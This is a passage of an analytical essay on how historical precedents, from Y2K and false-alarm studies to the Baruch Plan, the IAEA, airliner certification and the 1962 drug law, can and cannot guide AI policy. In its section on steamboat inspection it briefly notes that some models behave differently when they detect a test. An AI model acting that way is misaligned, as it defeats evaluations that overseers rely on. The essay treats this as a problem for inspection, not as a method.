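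The paradox does not prove that the repairs were worth the money, because the night would have been just as uneventful if they had been useless. A better test is to compare those who prepared with those who did not. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was unnecessary, since countries and small businesses that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. By one estimate, 1.5 million American small businesses had done nothing to prepare.

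Defenders of the Y2K repairs reply that the unprepared countries depended less on computers, and that everyone benefited when big software makers fixed their products. Some errors that people missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The bug was real, but it might have been cheaper to fix minor systems only after they failed.

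An AI company that adds safeguards to a model and then sees no disaster faces the same ambiguity. It can reduce the ambiguity by testing the model without the safeguards, in a setting where failure is harmless.

### The anthropic shadow

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. A list of accidents compiled from shipping companies still in business leaves out the accidents that bankrupted their owners, which is an example of survivorship bias. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that the history of our species has a similar bias, because people can only look back on a past that humanity survived.

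Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in the past, with a probability P of happening and a probability Q that humanity would survive it if it did. Of the possible histories in which humanity survives, the fraction that include the catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, that fraction is about 9 percent. Survivors who estimated P from how often such events appear in their own histories would, on average, arrive at less than a fifth of its true value.

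In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that this makes the historical record a biased guide to risk. A simple example supports him. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 10 percent risk of extinction per century and another 1,000 each had a 1 percent risk, about 349 of the dangerous planets and 904 of the safer ones would still have inhabitants after ten centuries. Someone who knew only that their own planet had survived should be about 72 percent confident that it was one of the safer ones. Survival is therefore evidence of low risk, which the formula for the shadow leaves out.

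John Leslie's firing squad example challenges one possible defense of the anthropic shadow, that our survival is no evidence about the risk of extinction because we could not have observed our own extinction. A prisoner faces fifty expert marksmen and finds himself alive after they fire. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has excellent reason to think that they meant to miss.

The dispute matters little for nuclear war, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors who knew about them. If P is 50 percent and Q is 90 percent, 47 percent of surviving histories include a war, which is close to the true risk. For an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, Q is zero, so no surviving history would include one, however high the risk. But even if Thomas is right and the four years without disaster count in full, they are still weak evidence, for the reasons already given.

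### Panics about novels, comics and lifts

The opposite argument also relies on disasters that never came. Its proponents reason that people have raised alarms about new technologies for centuries and the harm they feared did not happen, so the alarm about AI is probably false too.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law-review article, describes a recurring pattern in which new technologies "provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation". The Catholic Church first praised the printing press, then required approval for new books and listed forbidden ones. British critics around 1800 thought novels would corrupt women. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and publishers adopted a strict code to avoid regulation.

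Dickinson chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how often alarms are false. His main examples do not include leaded petrol, asbestos or thalidomide (a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children), which also led to warnings and then to laws. Most of his cases are about media, where the feared harm was to morals or attention, so they are a better guide to worries about chatbots and children than to worries about biological weapons.

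Two of the cases were not false alarms. The Church feared that printing would spread dissent and weaken its authority, and it was right. Most people today object to the censorship because they value free expression, not because the forecast was wrong. The other case is passenger lifts, the only one in which the machine itself could kill. Dickinson grants that there was "genuine risk". He mocks some of the laws that followed, such as a Minnesota act that required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people, but other laws required safety clutches and automatic doors. Those rules may have helped make modern lifts safe, so the lifts' good safety record isn't evidence that the early fear was misplaced.

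Dickinson's legal argument does not depend only on the panics, because he also argues that legislators know too little about new technology, that large companies shape the rules, and that detailed rules go out of date. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, returns to the idea of regulating AI use by use and argues that existing laws, with modifications, are enough. That could be true even if the headline's comparison with Covid is unfair. Covid killed millions of people, so the comparison works only as a complaint about the response to a real danger.

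### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's researchers tried to count false alarms. The first volume of the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covered only warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none that they thought suitable. The second volume (2013) was meant to fill this gap with a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

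They searched for cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation, and found 88, mostly in a few books critical of health and environmental scares. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had given scientists "high confidence" that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
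| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced" and that false positives are rare compared with ignored warnings. Their finding that 4 of 88 cases met their definition of a false positive shows that critics of regulation often cite bad examples. But the 88 cases came from those critics, not from a list of all alarms, so the finding does not show that false alarms are rare. The ignored warnings in the series were also hand-picked, so comparing the two numbers means very little.

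The definition also keeps the count of false alarms low. The vaccine scare was false and led British parents to leave children unvaccinated, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. An estimate of how often alarms are false should include it. It is also hard to be highly confident that something is harmless. According to the chapter, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not" category. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, false alarms would outnumber real risks 36 to 28.

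Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study labelled uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Some of the verdicts support this objection. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators class as generally safe.

A fairer sample would consist of alarms that someone listed before knowing how they turned out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to this. He used decades of hindsight to judge 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had identified earlier. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. By that standard, warnings about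 AI from leading computer scientists deserve more attention than the Brooklyn newspaper's did. But 31 health scares are a small sample, and those scientists are mostly forecasting what future systems will do rather than reporting harm they have measured.

### How many false alarms are too many

Even an accurate count of false alarms would not settle whether to act on the next warning. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, points out that a properly constructed warning is not proved wrong when the danger doesn't arrive. If forecasters say there is a 10 percent chance of a flood, they should expect no flood nine times out of ten.

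The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is one of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives. After an outbreak at an army base killed a soldier, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner say the decision was not obviously wrong, given that the virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918. A better criticism is that officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread. One adviser suggested this, but his committee never properly discussed it.

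About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but going down to the basement is still sensible because it takes a few minutes and may save a life. By Hand's formula, if a precaution would fully prevent a harm and its burden is a hundredth the size of that harm, it is worth taking when more than one alarm in a hundred is true. If the burden is half the size of the harm, more than half of the alarms have to be true. An alarm about AI could therefore be credible enough to justify outside audits but not a halt to development.

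## When a lesson carries over to AI

Even if historians proved that inspectors made steamboats safer, the boiler argument would depend on its similarity premise, that AI development resembles steamboats in whatever made inspection work. Supporters of a comparison usually list similarities and critics list differences, but these lists settle little because any two things have both.

### Which similarities matter

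In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets were probably inhabited because, like the Earth, they circle the sun, get their light from it and obey the same law of gravity, and some have moons. The similarities are real, but the argument is bad. Sunlight helps sustain life on Earth, but so do liquid water and a suitable temperature, and Reid had no evidence of either on Jupiter.

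In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things, which she called "horizontal" relations, from the causal links between the features of each, which she called "vertical" relations. An analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features helped to cause the outcome in the known case. Paul Bartha developed the idea in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He requires the arguer to state how the features of the known case produced the outcome, and to have some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case. He also requires that the new case not be known to lack a feature that contributed to the outcome.

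By this standard, it matters a great deal that a pressure test could reveal a weak steamboat boiler, while the difference in power source, wood for steamboats and electricity for AI models, is irrelevant.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Jeremy Hardie argue that a policy's success in one place is evidence that it will work in another only if two things are true. The policy must be able to produce its effect in the same way in the new place, and the new place must have the necessary support factors. These are the other conditions a policy needs to have its effect, as a match needs oxygen to light a fire.

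One of their examples is class size. In a large randomised trial in Tennessee in the 1980s, young children in classes of 13 to 17 learned more than those in classes of 22 to 25. In 1996 California began spending more than a billion dollars a year to shrink classes across the state, but its evaluators could not find a clear benefit. The state had needed thousands of extra teachers, and the share of teachers without full credentials rose from about 2 percent to more than 12 percent. The gains from smaller classes in Tennessee had depended on good teachers, and California ran short of them.

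People can also describe a successful policy too narrowly. A nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers how to feed their children, and malnutrition fell. A similar project in Bangladesh did little good, partly because husbands often did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled the food. The Indian project worked by teaching the people who decided what children ate, and in Tamil Nadu those people were the mothers.

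The lesson from steamboats may best be described as "test the machine for the fault that kills people, and stop it from running if it fails". Among other things, this approach needs a test that predicts the fault, an inspector with the power to keep a boat in port, and a boiler that stays in much the same condition for a month after the inspection. A government could give AI inspectors similar power. A good test is harder to find, because nobody knows all the ways a general-purpose model could cause harm, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The developer can also change what the model can do by connecting it to new tools the day after the inspection.

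Showing that a policy will carry over to AI requires evidence for all of its support factors. It is usually easier to show that the policy will not carry over, because one missing factor is enough unless something else can replace it.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it was never carried out.

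Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the plan in 2021 for its lessons about AI, attribute its failure to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, as Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

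This lesson carries over fairly well, because it depends on how governments behave and has little to do with uranium. But it is only a tendency. In 1922 Japan signed a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, and kept to it for more than a decade before pulling out.

It is also uncertain why the plan failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and might have rejected any plan that stopped it, however fair. If so, diplomats working on AI should worry less about fairness and more about whether each side wants a limit at all. Boudreaux and colleagues themselves think that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. We cannot tell from one failed negotiation whether the terms or Stalin's wish for a bomb was the cause, and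 Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge the problem of having a single case.

### Uranium, chips and model weights

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is a popular model for regulating AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an equivalent for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the model's other admirers.

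The agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs, and much of this work is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150, inspectors should find 550. If they find 520, the missing 30 kilograms are slightly more than the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

The same bookkeeping can't detect the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive, and the thief can make any number of further copies.

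Computer chips are a better match for uranium. They are physical objects, a few companies make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms treaties, thinks verification could be manageable for AI if inspectors concentrated on chips. Some differences still matter. Hidden chips give off no radiation, as Girish Sastry and colleagues point out in their case for controlling computing hardware. Inspectors who count chips can't tell from the count what the chips are computing. And physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, while better training methods keep lowering the number of chips a given model needs.

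The comparison therefore supports having inspectors verify a limit on very large training runs, which is a narrower proposal than an "IAEA for AI". Such checks could plausibly work for as long as those runs need so many specialized chips that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could not recover weights that had already leaked.

Some of the differences critics cite between nuclear technology and AI are smaller than they look. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments and experts had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it is. The long quarrel over Iran's uranium enrichment is an example. This weakens the objection that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none. Röhrlich also rejects the simple story that the shock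 of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They took more than a decade to set up the IAEA, and they adopted the instruments that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable.

It is also unclear how much the agency did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. In a RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts only ten that have ever acquired them. But the United States also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes, and offered some allies protection under its own weapons. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited declared sites in the 1980s while a secret weapons programme went on elsewhere. An AI agency with access only to declared data centres could likewise miss work at undeclared ones.

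### Secrets about bombs and codes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and saw that it might lead to a bomb. In early 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and within days of its April paper two German chemists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives. American journals began holding back papers in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

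In 2015, Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts as a possible precedent for AI and found that their success was limited or ambiguous at best. The efforts probably encouraged later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. The strongest evidence that they worked is that Szilard and Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about whether the missing result was the reason.

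Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, despite its strong security. In 2022, Toby Ord used this history to challenge some people's proposal that the leading AI project should put off most of its safety work until it is close to a very powerful system, then use its lead to do that work. Ord argues that even with security like that at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for the safety work.

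Ord's lesson may understate the danger for AI, because someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them. By contrast, the Soviet Union got a description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in the summer of 1945 but took four more years to test its first bomb, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors.

The question became urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods. They also want people to move quickly to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

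Szilard wanted to keep a weapon out of Hitler's hands for as long as possible, whereas the companies need secrecy only until people have replaced the weak systems. Suppose a bank needs a year to replace its system, and attackers would take 18 months to find the weaknesses unaided but three months with the published method. Secrecy then protects the bank. If attackers would need only nine months unaided, the bank is exposed for three months even if nothing leaks. Replacing the system also does not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

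Cryptography is a closer precedent for AI than the bomb is, because its secrets are also mathematical. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, secretly devised a form of public-key encryption that academics reinvented in 1977. IBM researchers discovered a powerful code-breaking method in 1974 and kept it secret at the government's request, and outsiders did not publish it until about 1990. These secrets lasted from four years to more than fifteen. AI may well shorten that time. Two companies made discoveries of this kind separately within months, although they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

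Anthropic and OpenAI also say that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That claim is consistent with keeping the methods secret, since delaying a discovery is useful even if it is inevitable. But the claim is a forecast about rivals, made by companies with an interest in continuing their research, and secrecy makes it harder to check. Drawing on the nuclear case, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy damages deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

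### Why airliners are reliable

People who want strict certification for AI often cite airliners, whose fatal accident rate has fallen several hundredfold since 1959. The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that certification alone cannot explain such reliability. The limit for catastrophic system failures is one in a billion flight hours, and by the statistical rule of three, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure to support that figure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many hours.

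Downer attributes the reliability of airliners to long service with designs that change slowly. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, investigators examine the crashes, and engineers correct the faults they find. Because the next model is much like the last, most of what they learned still applies to it. Manufacturers avoid radical innovations, even promising ones, until they have been tried on other kinds of aircraft.

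The Boeing 787 supports this account. It used a new type of lithium battery, which Boeing had estimated would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 two of the batteries failed within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX is harder for the account to explain. It revised a 1960s design, and one new piece of flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. If the software was the unfamiliar part, as a defender of Downer could say, then "slowly changing" has to mean more than keeping most of the old aircraft, and nobody can be sure in advance which small change is dangerous.

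If Downer is right, aviation's rules depend on support factors that AI largely lacks. AI models are used heavily, so developers can learn quickly about common failures such as wrong answers. But developers replace leading models within months, and each new model can do things its predecessor could not. Engineers can seldom trace a bad output to a faulty part, as crash investigators can with a cracked bolt. The aviation industry also learned from disasters that killed hundreds of people at a time. Downer uses this point against nuclear power, because there are only a few hundred reactors, of many designs, and learning about them from a series of meltdowns would be unacceptable.

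A law that copied aircraft certification for AI would reproduce aviation's safety record only if AI also changed more slowly. A hospital could apply this lesson on a small scale by using a model that has been in service for two years and leaving the newest one for less dangerous jobs. Whether the whole industry should slow down also depends on how much people would lose by waiting.

### Objections to the Manhattan Project comparison

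Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026) that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks policymakers need to give the government time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

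Gibbons does not reject every nuclear comparison. She compares an American president's power to order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent with the power of the heads of AI companies to release a model that could eventually harm millions. She finds the comparison helpful as a warning against giving so much responsibility to one person. The lesson carries over because in both cases one person's error or bad judgement can harm a great many others. But a second opinion is much easier to require for AI, because a company can spend months on a release, while a president may have only minutes to decide on a launch. She also points out that a released model does its harm later, when other people misuse it, so a second person's approval would not be enough.

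In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects more broadly that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and find a story whose unstated ending is comforting. They talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima, and they remember that the world survived the nuclear arms race. He thinks they therefore underestimate how new their situation is.

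Tooze's suspicion is about why people choose certain analogies, and rejecting an analogy for that reason alone would be the genetic fallacy. Not everyone chooses analogies for comfort, either. The experts who compared AI with nuclear war in a 2023 statement on extinction were not trying to comfort anyone. Still, people who pick a precedent already know how it ended, so Tooze's suspicion is a good reason to ask which precedents they left out.

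His other point is that the government paid for the Manhattan Project, whereas private companies are building AI with help from Wall Street. He describes today's dangerous technologies as products of "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of one year's American output. Investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure may average 3.6 percent of output a year from 2025 to 2032, according to an estimate that Tooze quotes in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026). He adds that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

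The difference weakens any argument that a government could stop AI development as easily as it could have cancelled a secret weapons programme, but it does not affect Ord's argument about leaks. Even without investors, the bomb was not easy to stop in practice. The Allies had originally set out to build it because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 they had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is usually named as the only scientist who left Los Alamos on moral grounds.

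In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) expects that people will build superintelligent AI if it is possible, because AI developers give reasons for continuing that sound much like those of the scientists who built the bomb. The shared motives are relevant, but the scientists would not have built the bomb without a government at war to pay for it. AI development depends instead on the private investment that Tooze describes, which could run out. Even if the forecast is right, it does not follow that anyone ought to build superintelligent AI.

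### Comparisons that do not need close similarity

Hatz defends nuclear comparisons against the complaint that AI is too different from nuclear technology. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Many use the comparison to supply concepts, to warn about what will not work, or to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss, rather than to propose copying a nuclear institution. In her view, none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and the differences are sometimes instructive. Because she included only works that found something to recommend, the sample can show how researchers use the comparison but not how often it helps.

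A concept borrowed from an earlier technology can suggest an AI policy, but it is not evidence that the policy would work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. If nuclear deterrence works, it is because each side can see an attack coming and can still strike back afterwards. The AI version works only if a country can notice a rival's dangerous project in time and disable it. The nuclear record cannot show whether countries can do this, so the evidence has to come from AI.

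Warnings from history can support a prescription, but Hatz understates how similar the past case must be to the present one. A policy's past failure is a reason to avoid it now only if the cause of the failure is present again. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning for diplomats because governments still dislike agreements that leave them weaker. If the plan had failed only because Stalin distrusted Baruch personally, diplomats could learn almost nothing from it.

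Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers discover that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. She is right, and one missing support factor is enough to establish such a lesson. The finding that bookkeeping cannot detect copied weights is a strong reason not to rely on bookkeeping for AI, but it does not show what to use instead.

The last use of history, widening the range of options, gives a policy the weakest support. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, governments between 1944 and 1951 seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, so it is a mistake to dismiss international control of AI as something no government would ever discuss. But the Baruch Plan was never adopted, so there is no record of whether it would have worked, let alone whether a version for AI would.

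### How the choice of analogy changes the advice

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and Vermeer's advice depends on what AI turns out to be like. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral (2024) rejects the nuclear comparison as counterproductive and proposes the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, as the model instead.

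| Comparison | AI it would suit | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear technology (Vermeer) | Very dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor | A broad international system of control |
| The internet (Vermeer) | Poses little risk | Governance like the internet's |
| Genetic engineering (Vermeer) | Dangerous but widely accessible | Governance like that of genetic engineering |
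| Encryption (Vermeer) | None in particular | Be cautious about copying this model |
| Human Genome Project (Coral) | Mainly a shared scientific opportunity | Universities, national laboratories and industry work together instead of hoarding access |

Vermeer's conditions are better than asking what AI is really like, because people can check them. But one AI model can meet several at once. It may be very expensive to train, cost very little to run once somebody has copied the weights, and be used mostly for homework help. The nuclear row fits its training, the genetic engineering row fits a leak of its weights, and the internet row fits the homework help. Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as precedents for AI, so the list could be missing a better comparison.

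Coral's analogy also fits some parts of AI better than others. From 1996, the leaders of the genome project agreed to release new DNA sequences within 24 hours. This helped researchers everywhere, and ordinary human DNA sequences are not much use as weapons. Results from AI research on diseases may be similarly useful and safe to share. But openness was a good policy partly because the results were harmless, so the argument fails for the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Geneticists face the same limit. When scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, some critics objected that this amounted to publishing instructions for making it.

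People who agree on the nuclear comparison still reach different conclusions, depending on which part of the history they choose. The commission that Gibbons cites wants the United States to race for advanced AI, while Guterres wants an international agency. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that, as with nuclear weapons, governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

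Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call this kind of reasoning an "analogy trap". Lawmakers who see AI as a product want safety checks before sale, those who see it as a platform want rules on content and data, and those who see it as infrastructure want testing and certification. The resulting laws overlap and sometimes conflict. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would instead treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and companies, with checks and balances among the four.

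That is another analogy, with constitutional government, and it has to pass the same test. James Madison expected separated powers to work because officials would defend their own branch against the others. An AI system that defended its own power against a government would alarm most people, so the checks would have to come from the other three.

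## Combining historical findings with value judgements

Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, but it leaves implicit how well the precaution works. A case history or a trial can help to estimate that. With effectiveness included, the policy rule is to adopt a measure if e × p × L is greater than C, where e is the share of the risk that the measure removes, p is the yearly probability of the harm without the measure, L is the size of the loss, and C is the measure's yearly cost.

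### An illustrative example

Suppose a country faces a 1 percent chance each year of an AI accident that would do 5,000 units of harm, where a unit might be a million dollars. Inspecting AI developers would cost 10 units a year. All the numbers here are invented.

| Share of risk removed (e) | Loss (L) | Yearly cost (C) | Yearly benefit (e × p × L) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10 | 5 | Reject |
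| 50% | 5,000 | 10 | 25 | Adopt |
| 50% | 5,000 | 30 | 25 | Reject |
| 50% | 10,000 | 30 | 50 | Adopt |

The first two rows differ only in how well inspection works (e), so evidence about e can reverse the decision. In the third row, someone adds a cost of 20 because inspection would also delay useful products, and this reverses the decision again. In the last row, someone else accepts all of that but thinks the accident would be twice as bad.

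History can help estimate e and p, and the physical quantities behind L and C, such as how many people an accident would kill or how many months a product would be late. It cannot show how many months of delay are as bad as one death. People have to make that judgement before they can express L and C in the same units.

Written out, the argument in the second row is valid:

1. Inspection would remove half of a 1 percent yearly risk.
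2. The accident would do 5,000 units of harm, and inspection would cost 10 units a year.
3. Governments ought to adopt any measure whose expected benefit exceeds its cost.
4. So governments ought to inspect AI developers.

The record of steamboat inspection is relevant mainly to the first line, and only if the support factors for inspection are also present for AI. The third line is the value premise, and it has to allow for alternatives, as in the boiler argument. If a liability law would remove 40 percent of the risk at a cost of 2, its net benefit would be 18, compared with 15 for inspection. A government that could adopt only one of the two should then choose the liability law.

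### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

American drug approval is a good test of the rule because economists have tried to measure both sides of it. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected its evidence of safety within a fixed time. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market because she thought the company had not tested it properly. But the company had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets as an experimental drug. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 Americans took them, and that ten women who did so early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

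Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective. It also removed the FDA's deadline and gave the agency control over tests on people.

In a 2024 Cato Institute article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson call this law a second and worse thalidomide tragedy because it led to fewer good drugs. They cite two drug researchers who think the new tests would have missed thalidomide's dangers. Even if the researchers are right, other parts of the law would have helped. Kelsey had to keep finding reasons to send the application back before time ran out, and the law removed that pressure. The law also restricted the loosely controlled experimental use that had harmed the American babies.

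*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the best-known estimate of how much the law reduced the introduction of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted an equation to data from the years before the law, and it predicted about 41 a year afterwards, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. A comparison with Britain also suggests that the law reduced introductions. America introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

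The fall in new drugs would have been welcome if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors who had been fooled by advertising would stop prescribing a useless drug once they had tried it. But new drugs from before 1962 mostly kept their market share for four years, so he inferred that few were useless. He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million through weaker price competition. He put their savings from avoiding ineffective drugs at no more than $100–150 million a year, and probably less than half that. He compared the net effect to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

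Peltzman's inference fails if doctors can't tell a useless drug from a good one. Seidman thinks they generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. One of Peltzman's own checks also supports him less than his conclusion suggests. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of such drugs had halved, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

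The FDA told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that important new drugs were still arriving at a steady rate, and that Americans lacked no valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". As Seidman points out, the second claim is almost circular, because the FDA decided which drugs met that description. The pharmacologist William Wardell made a more useful comparison by examining individual drugs sold in Britain but not in the United States. He concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the extra caution. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded that some of the missing drugs offered real improvements, though he still opposed repealing the law.

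Delaying approval can also expose people to the harm that testing is meant to prevent. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that people turn to unsafe or ineffective treatments outside the FDA's control while they wait for approved ones. He also finds that the fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. The vaccine finding is strong evidence for fast approval in a pandemic, but weaker evidence for fast approval of an ordinary sleeping pill.

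### Deaths from bad drugs and deaths from delay

The economist Stanley Lebergott told the same Senate subcommittee that it was "choosing one set of deaths and suffering and illness and cost against another". Suppose strict testing prevents 100 deaths a year from bad drugs but causes 150 through delay. People who agree on these figures can still want opposite policies. Someone who counts all deaths equally should want looser rules. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad for a government to approve a drug that kills a patient as to let a patient die waiting should keep the strict rules, because the 100 deaths they prevent then count as 200, which outweighs the 150 from delay.

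There are reasons to weigh deaths caused by approved drugs differently from deaths caused by delay. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and patients who take an approved drug are relying on the FDA's judgement. But part of the difference may arise because the victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify. A child deformed by a drug can appear at a congressional hearing, whereas nobody knows which patients would have survived with a drug that was never developed. An FDA commissioner said he could not find a single hearing about the agency's failure to approve a drug. This difference in visibility explains why politicians favour caution, but it is not a reason to give deaths from delay less weight.

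### Who has to prove what

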